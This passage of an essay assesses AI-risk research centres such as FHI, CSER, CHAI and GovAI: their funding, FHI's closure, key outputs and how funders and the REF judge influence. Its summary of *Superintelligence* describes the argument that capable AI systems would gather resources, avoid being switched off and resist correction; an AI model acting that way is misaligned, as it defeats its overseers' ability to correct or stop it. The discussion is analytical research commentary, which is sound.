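The reinsurance company Amlin provided about a fifth of FHI's funding up to 2016. It wanted to know whether insurers were creating a shared risk by relying on the same few catastrophe models. FHI and Amlin studied the biases and incentives involved, and in 2015 finished a system for scoring this risk. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it on. Yet it was arguably transdisciplinary in the OECD's sense, because a company brought the problem and helped to work on it. FHI might never have chosen the subject if it could have refused the money.

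That freedom came after 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, with few restrictions. The second grant was about three times the total FHI had received from the Oxford Martin School, Amlin and private donors in its first decade. FHI set up teams on AI governance and biological risks, among other subjects, and grew to around 40 staff. But it never spent a large part of the 2018 grant, because its parent department, the Faculty of Philosophy, had little capacity to process appointments and later stopped them.

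FHI hired people for two or three years at a time and offered an extension to, by Sandberg's estimate, perhaps 30 per cent of them. He defends this as a way to take chances on unusual people at a university where dismissing anyone is nearly impossible, and he thinks it favoured people who loved the work over careerists. It must also have favoured people who could afford an insecure job. The policy meant that most recruits left after two or three years, about as long as some of the Aarhus centres needed to settle on a direction.

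Sandberg says that FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. Exceptions included Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who arrived in 2017 to lead the work on AI governance. Otherwise FHI relied heavily on junior researchers and on people such as Bostrom who had studied several subjects. But staff often found that even applicants for junior posts had too little interest in connecting their work with anyone else's. In 2018 FHI therefore started a two-year programme for young researchers and scholarships for doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology.

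### Why FHI closed

In the closing statement on its website, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. The faculty froze fundraising and hiring in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed FHI on 16 April 2024. Staff once counted 308 emails that they had to read and write before they could use a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved.

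Oxford said in a statement that it regularly considers how best to organise its research and that it decided to close FHI after doing so. It praised FHI's contribution but gave no specific reason for the closure. Bostrom told Ough that the university had cited a lack of capacity to manage the institute. In January 2023 Bostrom had apologised for a racist email he wrote in 1996, and the university had suspended him while it investigated. It concluded that he did not hold racist views, and Bostrom says it told him that the email played no part in the closure.

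FHI's staff were also partly responsible. Sandberg admits that they put too little effort into university politics and badly misjudged several messages to other parts of Oxford. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021, he wrote to Bostrom criticising him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university.

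FHI also had a deeper mismatch with the faculty that housed it. As FHI expanded, it outgrew the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. The mismatch did not make the closure inevitable. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied large questions about the future but wrote more conventional papers, was still operating in the same faculty in November 2024.

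FHI lost research as well as staff because of the dispute. During the first wave of COVID-19, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project there and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the project needed software engineers from outside Oxford. The university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept, so the extension never happened.

### Four other centres

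The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) have outlasted FHI.

| Centre | Host | Main known funding | Disciplines | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSER | Cambridge | Donors, including $1 million from the Future of Life Institute | Broad, covering biological, environmental and AI risks | Open |
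| Leverhulme Centre | Cambridge, with partners elsewhere | £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust | Broad, from machine learning to literary studies | Open |
| CHAI | Berkeley's AI laboratory | $5.6 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, then gifts | Mostly computer science | Open |
| GovAI | Independent since 2021 | Donors | Policy, economics, forecasting and technical governance | Open and hiring |

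The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Its first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015, according to its *About us* page. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* grant page says that the institute's money allowed CSER to fund a director for five years, and the historian Matthew Connelly took the post in July 2023. The political scientist S. M. Amadae replaced him less than two years later, in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* page.

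Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* describes the early history of the Leverhulme Centre, which CSER helped to launch. The centre opened in October 2016 with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Its ten-year grant gave it the kind of stability that Sandberg considers more valuable than a large sum. Ten years have now passed, and on its page *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, the University of Cambridge invites philanthropists and companies to support the centre. Both Cambridge centres now belong to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which was still announcing new projects in July 2026.

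CHAI has a narrower range of disciplines. Its director, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, calls it an interdisciplinary hub "focused on technical AI safety" in a *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023). The call for posters for its tenth annual workshop listed 15 topics, of which only governance, ethics and the effects of AI on society were mainly non-technical (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2026). A call for posters is a rough guide to what a centre does, but CHAI may be an AI laboratory that welcomes visitors from other fields. If so, it is unfair to judge it by how well it combines disciplines.

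GovAI began as Dafoe's group at FHI, where it became the largest team, and left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes growth from 11 to 17 researchers in a year. Its work falls into six areas, such as the economics of AI and the design of regulation, which are closer to questions than to academic disciplines. Dividing the work this way might have prevented the silos at the Premature Birth Center. GovAI still offers short contracts despite its independence. In August 2026 a listing on Fundit, *GOVAI Research Fellows*, advertised renewable two-year posts, much like those FHI had offered.

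### The estimate that 47 per cent of jobs were at risk

FHI's best-known number comes from *The Future of Employment*, which the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne circulated in 2013 and published in a journal in 2017. They worked in an Oxford programme on future technology that FHI counted among its projects.

They started with a US government database that describes the skills each occupation needs. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations and labelled each as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine features of a job, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or persuasion it takes. The model gave a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Those that scored above 0.7 employed 47 per cent of American workers.

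Neither machine learning nor economics would easily have produced this number alone. The machine-learning researchers gave Frey informed labels and probably a less crude model than he would otherwise have had. The economics let Osborne go beyond discussing which tasks a computer might do and estimate how many people do them for a living.

The quality of "The Future of Employment" is more doubtful, because its result depends on opinions about 70 occupations and it treats everyone with the same job title as doing the same work. The economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) instead used a survey of what individual workers do, and estimated that only 9 per cent of US jobs were highly automatable. They found that many people in jobs classed as automatable spend part of their time on things that are hard to automate, such as dealing with other people.

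Sandberg calls the 47 per cent figure "widely cited (and misunderstood)". Frey and Osborne estimated what technology could do, perhaps within a decade or two, not how many people would lose their jobs. The lack of mass unemployment since 2013 therefore doesn't refute them. Their account of which jobs are safe has held up poorly. They treated originality and social skill as obstacles to automation and found that well-paid, educated workers were at less risk, but language models now write, program and hold conversations. In one study in GovAI's report, companies with more technology workers tend to be more exposed to these models. On average, the models could directly affect 17 per cent of the tasks in a US company's workforce, and 47 per cent if companies partly built them into other software. The second figure matches Frey and Osborne's by coincidence, since theirs is a share of jobs.

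### The report on malicious uses of AI

FHI held a workshop in 2017 on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. This led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which had 26 authors from universities, companies and campaign groups. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER led the writing. The report covers threats to digital security (such as automated hacking), physical security (such as drone attacks) and political security (such as fake videos).

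Machine-learning researchers knew what AI could do or would soon be able to do. Computer security specialists knew how attackers choose targets and how defenders find weaknesses. Lawyers and policy researchers could say how governments might respond. Much of the report did not need all three groups. A security specialist could have written most of the material on hacking without help, which makes that part closer to multidisciplinary than interdisciplinary work.

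The recommendations are better integrated. Brundage, Avin and their co-authors suggest that AI researchers adopt habits from computer security, such as attacking their own systems to find flaws and reporting flaws to the developer before the public. They also ask whether researchers should sometimes delay or limit publication. This question goes beyond borrowing from computer security because they had to work out where the comparison fails. Nobody can recall a published model, whereas a software company can usually repair a flaw once someone reports it.

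The report's general warning has held up well. At the start of 2026, GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, one of the report's 26 authors, pointed to increasingly notable examples of AI in both cyberattack and cyberdefence. But the report gave few probabilities, so it could not easily have been wrong. It also had no separate heading for biological attacks, a risk that several leading developers now test their models for. In *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes quote CSER's claim to the UK's research assessors that its staff had changed international norms on publishing AI research. The report could well deserve part of the credit, though OpenAI and others were debating the same question.

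### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) began as a chapter on AI in a book about threats to human existence, which he started in 2009. In it, he examines what would happen if machines became far more capable than people. He argues that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could pursue almost any goal, including a worthless one. He also argues that most goals give a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. If both claims are right, people would need to work out how to control such a system before building it, because it might resist correction afterwards.

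Philosophy supplied the arguments about control and the discussion of which values a machine should have. Computer science and neuroscience supplied possible routes to superintelligence, including detailed copying of a human brain. Economics supplied an account of what might happen to wages and populations if people could copy digital workers at will. The argument about control depends on the philosophy, but there would be little reason to think it concerns anything real without the technical material.

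Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* alone, though no single discipline could have produced it. He had studied philosophy, mathematics, logic, AI, physics and computational neuroscience, so a score based on how many disciplines a publication's authors come from could easily miss the book's range. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) gave him time and colleagues who discussed the drafts in a study group and wrote their own papers on parts of the problem. He had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s and might have written some version of the book elsewhere.

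The main premise of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that very capable general AI deserved serious attention, has held up better than the book's details. Bostrom suggested that computers might beat the best human at Go in about a decade if progress continued at the same rate, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, less than two years after the book came out. He also gave much of his attention to a single system with a fixed goal that its designers had specified badly. Developers instead trained general models on huge amounts of human writing, and these models usually understand what people mean. They may still not reliably act on that understanding, so Bostrom's concern about control still applies.

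One of the better criticisms came from within FHI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI might develop as a collection of services for particular tasks, which would reduce the need for a single agent with its own goals. Sandberg thinks this anticipated many later developments. But Drexler's picture has become less reassuring since then, as AI agents that plan and act for their users have spread.

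The book was influential, though perhaps not always as Bostrom intended, since a warning about a powerful technology can also attract people to it. Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI, and in 2015 he helped to found OpenAI, which went on to build some of the most advanced models.

### An integrated study from 2025

GovAI's recent work includes a study relevant to deciding whether to release an AI model. Several AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but the scores don't measure how many people might die. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (December 2025), which GovAI's annual report summarises, Luca Righetti tries to use such scores to estimate the number of deaths.

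Righetti combines historical cases, expert opinion and forecasts based on how often comparable events have happened. He estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. That would mean an average of 12,000 extra deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion.

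An increase of 0.85 percentage points means roughly one extra epidemic every 118 years. For deaths to average 12,000 a year, each epidemic would have to kill about 1.4 million people. The dollar figure comes to a little over $8 million per death.

The study passes the removal question because its final estimate needs biology to establish what an attacker must be able to do, evidence from past attacks to estimate how often people try, and economics to put a price on the harm. If the biologists decided that making the virus was easier than planning its release, the same test score would imply a different number of deaths. As with *Superintelligence*, one author combined the fields, but six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed the work. Their median estimates were similar to Righetti's, though every forecast was highly uncertain. A company could reasonably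 use the method to find out which assumptions matter most, but it would be unwise to treat the figure of 12,000 as a measurement.

### Papers, people and new fields

FHI's defenders would say that its main achievement was starting new fields and training the people in them, which a list of publications doesn't show. It held conferences on catastrophic risk and AI when few academics studied either, gave AI governance its first research agenda, and produced GovAI. Ough lists alumni such as Jan Leike, who later helped develop a method, now used by every major developer, for training language models on people's judgements of their answers. GovAI makes a similar case for itself. In 2025, 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships, and former participants in its programmes moved to employers including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute.

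This is a reasonable way to judge a centre in a subject that has no journals or departments yet. Early papers may matter mainly because they persuade others that a question can be studied. Counting papers would also have rewarded FHI for its grant-driven years and given it little credit for Leike's later work.

But a centre's contribution to a field or a career is much harder to determine than its contribution to a paper. Someone who applies for a fellowship in AI governance already wants to work on AI governance and might have found another way into the field. Sandberg himself says that FHI was often not the only early group and that many of its associates "contributed the lion's share of field building". The comparison of accepted and rejected applicants described earlier would work well for GovAI's fellowships. If applicants who narrowly missed a place were just as likely as fellows to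 be working in the field three years later, the fellowships would have done little to enlarge the field, though they might still have improved people's work.

A centre can create a new field that does poor research. If the field's members mostly read one another, the centre has created another of the niches that Jacobs complains about. Outsiders can at least read a centre's papers and check whether the arguments are sound. Training and field-building were probably FHI's largest effects, but they make the quality of its papers more important, because FHI's recruits took their ideas from those papers.

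### Whether the centres shared one outlook

Critics say that FHI's researchers came from many disciplines but shared one point of view. *End of the Future of Humanity*, in Biopolitical Times, argues that they soon turned to promoting effective altruism, longtermism, genetic enhancement and transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits), which it calls "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies". The student newspaper Cherwell, in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, also linked FHI's work closely to longtermism. Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who found Bostrom's old email, presented it as evidence that eugenics lay behind the movement.

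Parts of FHI's history support the milder version of this charge. Bostrom and Sandberg belonged to the same online transhumanist group before FHI existed. Sandberg says that effective altruism influenced which subjects FHI chose, and a colleague he quotes attributes its success to having the right people and "a particular intellectual culture". From 2021 FHI shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Short contracts let FHI keep the people who fitted in best. Researchers from different disciplines who all agree about what matters most may never ask whether they have chosen the right question.

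Funding could have the same effect across several centres. Open Philanthropy supported both FHI and CHAI, and the Future of Life Institute supported both FHI and CSER. A researcher who thought extreme risks were a distraction would have had little reason to apply to either funder, though this doesn't show that donors dictated any conclusions.

FHI's supporters can reply that universities had an outlook too, which led them to neglect pandemics and advanced AI until both became hard to ignore. An unpopular concern may not be studied properly until there is a group of people who share it. FHI's members also disagreed about important matters. Drexler, for example, criticised the usual picture of superintelligence. An author's views about genetic enhancement also don't determine whether their argument about AI is right.

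The charge fits Cambridge less well. The Leverhulme Centre's subjects include feminist approaches to AI and how AI can worsen injustice. CSER's *Written evidence (RSK0063)* (Avin, Sundaram and colleagues), a submission to a parliamentary committee, treats global injustice as a cause of extreme risks and warns that rising inequality could undermine efforts to reduce them. It also cites two works that Torres co-wrote.

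The reply adequately defends individual pieces of research, which readers can judge for themselves. It is a weaker defence of FHI's choice of subjects, because readers can't judge studies that nobody there thought of doing. Recruiting from another discipline would not have solved this if the recruits had all come through the same movement. FHI would also have needed a few staff who doubted that the far future should come first and had enough seniority and job security to say so.

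## How universities and funders judge these institutes

An institute can choose its own staff and questions, but it depends on outsiders for money and reputation. They judge it in four main ways:

| Procedure | What goes in | Who decides | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Papers, books and reports | Academics, often from one discipline | Whether anyone outside academia used the work |
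| Impact case study | A short account by the university, with supporting evidence | Academics and people who use research | What would have happened anyway |
| Review of a whole institute | Documents, interviews and audits | A panel that the funder appoints | Whether particular pieces of work combine disciplines |
| Philanthropic assessment | Whatever the foundation asks for | The foundation's staff and donors | The views of people who reject its priorities |

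### Fitting a centre into one subject

The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) uses peer review and impact case studies. In the 2021 exercise, universities submitted work to 34 subject panels. Publications counted for 60 per cent of the result, impact outside academia for 25 per cent and the research environment for 15 per cent. The panels graded publications for originality, significance and rigour, and impact for reach and significance. They published one set of impact grades for each university's submission in a subject, so outsiders can't tell how well any single case study did.

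Cambridge entered both CSER and the Leverhulme Centre under philosophy, and Oxford did the same with FHI, although all three had staff from many other fields. The REF gave each panel advisers on interdisciplinary research, but a university still had to link each case study to research by the unit it was submitting.

This affected how Cambridge described the work. *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, the University of Cambridge's case study on the Leverhulme Centre, states that Cambridge philosophers led or exclusively carried out all the underpinning research. Its seven publications suggest a wider mix of people. Kanta Dihal, a literary scholar, co-wrote two of them. Another describes the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that tests AI systems on abilities studied in animals, and two of its three authors are not on the case study's list of Cambridge staff. *Existential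 Risk*, the university's case study on CSER, likewise credits philosophers with making all the selected impact possible, but its staff list includes the economist Partha Dasgupta.

These statements may be accurate, since a philosopher can lead a mixed team. But Cambridge had no reason to explain what an economist or a programmer had added, and neither document contained much that an assessor could apply the removal question to.

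The check on research quality was also loose. The underpinning research had to merit at least two stars out of four. Cambridge wrote that CSER's six publications had all passed peer review "and thus" met this standard, but passing peer review doesn't show what grade a paper deserves. One of the six was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Cambridge cited as a preprint and Oxford cited as a research report.

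The next REF, planned for 2029, keeps the case studies and the 25 per cent weight for impact, so centres will still need to prove their influence in much the same way.

### How universities build a claim of influence

The 2021 form allowed about 500 words on the research, 750 on its impact and ten sources of evidence. In that space, a university had to show that someone outside academia came across the research and did something differently as a result. Changes of mind are harder to document than publications, so universities collect testimonials from officials, executives and campaigners.

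Some of the evidence shows only that people paid attention. *AI*, the University of Oxford's case study for FHI, reports that *Superintelligence* sold over 250,000 copies and reached more than 7 million people. The larger figure appears to be the sum of 4.8 million views of Bostrom's talk on TED's website and 2.2 million on YouTube. If so, it counts views of a talk as people reached by a book, and counts anyone who watched twice as two people.

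Oxford has better evidence that the book influenced Open Philanthropy. The foundation recommended the book in 2015 when it explained why it was considering AI as a priority, and in 2016 its chief executive named the book as one reason for taking the risk seriously. The foundation gave these explanations publicly at the time, years before Oxford needed them for the REF, so they are more reliable than a letter written later to help a colleague. By 2020 the foundation had committed about $115 million to projects on the risks of advanced AI, but Oxford can't claim the whole sum because the book was only one of the foundation's reasons.

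The clearest example of CSER's influence is the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of British MPs and peers. A 2018 paper co-written by Natalie Jones, then a Cambridge doctoral student, recommended creating such a group. CSER researchers then set it up with politicians from several parties and ran its secretariat for the first year. Its coordinator told the University of Cambridge that without CSER's research the group "would not exist". This is plausible because CSER researchers helped found the group, but the coordinator was not a neutral source.

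The group's achievements are less clear. By the time of the REF, it had held five events on technological risks and launched an inquiry into long-term policymaking. Its co-chair, Lord Bird, confirmed that a draft bill on future generations would not exist without CSER. But all-party groups cannot make policy, and a draft bill does not change the law until Parliament passes it.

All three centres also claimed influence on OpenAI, and these claims are harder to assess. Cambridge says that a workshop in February 2018 helped to shape the company's charter, which warned against competitive races two months later. It cites only the charter, which can show that OpenAI shared the centre's concern but not where OpenAI got it. CSER's case study links OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay publishing some results to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. But Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote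 that report, worked at OpenAI at the time, so the company may have helped to write the advice it later followed.

Oxford's claim has a similar problem. The university says FHI researchers "led by Miles Brundage" contributed to an OpenAI report on trustworthy AI in April 2020. According to the staff list in the same document, Brundage had left Oxford in August 2018, and by 2020 he worked for OpenAI. FHI may well have influenced OpenAI by training people the company hired, but that is different from persuading the company with research.

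### Who created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation?

The Leverhulme Centre's most important claim about British policy concerns the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which the UK government set up to advise it on data and AI. In the summary of its case study, the University of Cambridge writes that the Leverhulme Centre's research "led to" the inclusion of AI governance in the CDEI's remit. Later in the case study, it calls the Leverhulme Centre "partly responsible" and describes it as one of many organisations lobbying for such a body.

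Cambridge offers four kinds of evidence:

- A House of Commons committee agreed with a suggestion by Huw Price, the centre's academic director, and recommended a standing commission on AI.
- The centre made the case for a new body in written evidence to a House of Lords committee.
- Civil servants consulted its researchers several times while working out the remit.
- Cora Govett, a senior official in the responsible department, wrote that Stephen Cave, the centre's executive director, had "heavily shaped" the CDEI's early programme.

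Oxford claims credit for the same Commons recommendation on behalf of FHI, based on testimony that Owen Cotton-Barratt gave in March 2016, and cites the same paragraphs of the committee's report. Both universities can be right that their researcher informed the committee. But if hearing either man would have been enough, the committee would have made the recommendation without the other. Adding up universities' claims can therefore greatly exaggerate what their research changed.

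The dates also weaken the link to research. The committee reported in 2016, and the government announced the CDEI in its budget of November 2017. None of the seven publications listed in the Leverhulme Centre's case study appeared before 2018. Price and Cave may have given officials ideas that they and their colleagues published later, but if so, the government used their advice rather than the papers.

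Judging the centre's effect means asking what would have happened without it. The CDEI would probably still have existed, because the Conservative Party had promised a commission on data use and ethics in its 2017 manifesto. Its remit would probably also have included AI, because the Commons committee and many other organisations wanted a body to cover it. The CDEI's early work is what would most likely have been different. Govett recalls that Cave helped to identify the ethical challenges and that the centre contributed to a discussion paper on "targeting", which helped her team work out the main policy questions.

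That would be a worthwhile contribution, and Govett was well placed to see it. But in the testimony Cambridge quotes, she does not say what her team would have done if Cave had been unavailable. They might have found another academic with similar advice, or missed something important. An evaluator could compare drafts of the remit and work programme from before and after the meetings with Cave, and look for ideas that only the Leverhulme Centre had proposed. Interviews with officials who had dealt with several of the lobbying organisations would also help. Even proof of influence on the CDEI's plans would not show whether the CDEI changed how anyone used AI.

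The same case study contains a better-supported claim. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, paid the Leverhulme Centre to study which questions the new Ada Lovelace Institute should work on. The institute is an independent body that examines the social effects of data and AI. Tim Gardam, the foundation's chief executive, wrote that the institute's mission statement and strategy reflected the study's conclusions. The foundation had asked its question in advance, and anyone can check the document in which the answer was used. Gardam had some reason to be positive because his foundation had paid for the research, but he did not have to guess which of many lobbyists had influenced the result.

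### When the funder is also the witness

A foundation can assess an institute however it likes, without holding an open competition, appointing outside reviewers or publishing its reasons. This lets it support a subject that has no journals or departments yet, as Open Philanthropy did with FHI. A REF panel, by contrast, judges work that already exists.

The drawback is that the foundation may share the institute's assumptions, or have learned them from it. A programme officer at Open Philanthropy told the University of Oxford that FHI was an "invaluable pioneer and thought partner". Oxford rightly presented this as evidence of impact. It is weaker evidence that FHI's research was right, because the foundation had adopted some of FHI's arguments before deciding how much money to give it.

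Open Philanthropy explained publicly in 2015 and 2016 why it made AI a priority, which gives outsiders more to examine than many donors do. But those reasons can justify studying AI risk without showing that a particular centre does it well. A foundation could assess a centre's research by paying reviewers from outside its usual circle, including some who reject the foundation's priorities, to read a random sample of it.

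FHI never managed to spend part of its 2018 grant, which also shows why an institute's administration matters. The faculty held up FHI's hiring, a problem that somebody auditing the arrangements between the two might have predicted but that readers of FHI's papers could not have.

### Two reviews of the Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute's funders have examined it in this more comprehensive way. The Turing opened in 2015 and is now the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Its work is far broader than AI risk, but has included AI ethics and security. Its core funding comes mainly from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of the government agency UK Research and Innovation (UKRI).

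EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) reports the conclusions of a panel that worked from May to December 2023. The chair, six outside members and an EPSRC adviser read documents from the institute and interviewed its staff and partners, as well as other researchers, companies and officials. Meanwhile, UKRI audited the institute's governance and spending. The panel judged the quality of the institute's programme, its strategy, impact and leadership, and the value it added to what others were already doing.

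The panel found strong evidence of high-quality research at the Turing and considered work across disciplines one of the main benefits of such an institute. It praised Living with Machines, which joined technology researchers with humanities scholars, and a health data laboratory that brought experts together to answer the government's questions about COVID-19. It was less sure that the Turing's ethics work reached the rest of the institute, so it encouraged closer links and suggested that the Turing build its ethical findings into its research programmes.

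The panel found it hardest to judge what the Turing added. Some people told the panel that a single university could have run the Turing's programmes, and others disagreed. Several academics complained that the Turing competed with them for grants. The panel concluded that only some programmes added something new, but it relied mostly on opinions. Comparing the Turing's projects with similar ones at universities would have been more informative, but slower and more expensive.

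The panel also found it hard to tell how the Turing had spent its core grant, which made value for money difficult to judge. Each board member could veto decisions, and the founding universities had too much influence. EPSRC was partly to blame for the weak planning because it had recently provided core funding one year at a time. The panel recommended at least £15 million a year, on condition that the Turing changed its governance, clarified its strategy and produced proper business and financial plans. UKRI agreed to £100 million over five years, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*.

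The Alan Turing Institute then cut back sharply. According to its *Annual Report 2024-25*, managers reviewed over 100 projects and decided to close, spin out or complete 78 that did not fit the new strategy. Jean Innes, then the chief executive, wrote that this was "no reflection on the quality of the work". The 78 include projects that finished or moved elsewhere as well as those that managers stopped, so the figure is not a count of failures.

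In July 2025 the technology secretary wrote to the institute, and the government pressed it to do more on defence and national security. In August a whistleblowing complaint to the charity regulator accused the Turing's leaders of misusing public funds and creating a toxic workplace, according to Holyrood's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*. Innes announced her departure on 4 September, and Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) linked it to the political pressure. Two weeks later the minister Lord Vallance told Parliament that the Turing had made progress but still needed to move away from a broad portfolio, in an answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025).

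UKRI published another review, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, in April 2026. It describes clear evidence of scientific excellence but concludes that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted the Turing to have a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, and to bring back external scientific advice. UKRI gave the institute until September to develop a plan and measures of success, which would then be independently assessed.

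The next verdict was more favourable. On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress" towards better value for taxpayers and that the institute was on the right trajectory. This does not establish that the Turing now provides satisfactory value, but it seems to have avoided the closure that some critics had called for.

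### Whether breadth failed or the funder changed its aim

The Turing may have tried to do too much. The 2023 panel could not see how its many activities fitted together, and Innes called the need to focus the "crucial lesson" of its first ten years. The timing of the cuts supports her view. Managers made their decisions about the 78 projects in 2024–25, before the technology secretary's letter of July 2025, so the push towards defence can't explain all of the cuts.

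The other reading is that the government changed what it wanted. The 2023 panel supported a strategy with three themes: defence and national security, the environment, and health. It considered this vision appropriate for the next five years. Less than three years later, UKRI's reviewers wanted one mission with security and defence at its core. An excellent project on heart disease would have fitted the strategy in 2024 but looked badly aligned in 2026, even if its work was just as good.

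Both readings seem partly right. Excessive breadth best explains the first round of cuts, and the change of aim explains much of the criticism of the Turing's alignment in 2026. The finding on value for money is harder to interpret, because the reviewers recommended that the Turing and EPSRC agree a framework for measuring it, which suggests the two had not yet settled what would count as good value.

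Neither reading shows that interdisciplinary research failed. An institute that covers few topics can still bring many disciplines to each one. Protecting a power grid from AI-assisted attacks, for example, could require engineers, computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers. Advocates of focused institutes, including Rhoten, would probably welcome the change for that reason. The danger is that a defence institute will hire only from disciplines that defence officials already recognise. The Turing's annual report describes its work on society and policy as "demand-led", so social scientists there may have less say in choosing the questions they study.

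### How interdisciplinary proposals fare in funding panels

Core funding does not cover all of an institute's costs, so its researchers also have to compete for project grants. There is good evidence that interdisciplinary proposals can be at a disadvantage. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, studied all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. Their data include rejected proposals, which makes them much more useful than a list of funded proposals.

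Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research fields and give each chosen field a percentage. Bromham and colleagues arranged the fields in a tree, with related fields on nearby branches, and scored each proposal from 0 for a single field to 1 for an even mixture of very distant fields. If d is the score, their fitted chance of success is:

1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403d))

This gives success rates of 20.5 per cent for a proposal in a single field, 17.4 per cent for one halfway up the scale and 14.7 per cent for the most interdisciplinary. The pattern remained after the team allowed for the main field, the number of investigators and the type of university.

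Bromham and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so their study can't show that the reviewers were biased. They accept that interdisciplinary proposals might be less focused or weaker on average. But reviewers may have struggled with the parts outside their own fields. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, adds that specialists may be poorly equipped to judge how a project plans to combine its parts, even if each of them understands one part well.

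For *Partial and particularistic*, Oxley (2025) observed grant panels and interviewed their members, and found some direct support for this explanation. Individual reviewers tended to assess only part of an interdisciplinary proposal and to favour their own field's way of thinking. On a proposal about how many trials an AI model needs before release, a computer scientist might therefore look for a new testing method and a lawyer for a new legal argument. A project whose main contribution was to connect the two could disappoint both reviewers.

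The review procedure may affect how interdisciplinary proposals score. Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022), in *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*, examined 1,928 proposals to COST, a European programme that does not sort proposals into disciplinary panels. Applicants name up to five research areas, and COST uses these to find reviewers with matching expertise. Across 5,330 evaluations, interdisciplinarity had a negligible effect on scores, whatever the fields of the proposals or reviewers.

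This doesn't prove that removing the panels removed the penalty. COST pays for international research networks, so its reviewers may be more sympathetic to breadth than reviewers of ordinary research projects. Seeber (2022) acknowledges in *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone* that the result may not hold for national schemes or for grants to individuals and small teams. The Australian and European studies also measured interdisciplinarity differently.

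Interdisciplinary researchers can still win as much money as others, or more, even with a lower success rate for each proposal. *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* (2021) compared matched pairs of researchers who had already won grants. Those who worked across disciplines went on to win more grants and larger ones, even though their research had less impact. They may have applied more often, learned to write better proposals or found funders who wanted such work. The comparison left out anyone who never won a grant, so it doesn't show whether interdisciplinary work helps or hurts a young researcher seeking a first one.

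Funders of AI institutes should choose reviewers with expertise in each major part of a proposal and ask at least one of them to judge how the parts fit together. This costs little compared with setting up a new institute. A funder that doubted the benefit could send the same proposals to both disciplinary panels and reviewers chosen this way, then compare the proposals each group chose and how those projects turned out.

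## Research at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government that funds it, so it doesn't have to persuade grant panels. Its staff test advanced AI models, often before release, though they can test a model early only if its developer agrees. They advise ministers on what they find, which puts them closer to government decisions than the university centres are. They also publish research and give away software.

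### Place in government, staff and money

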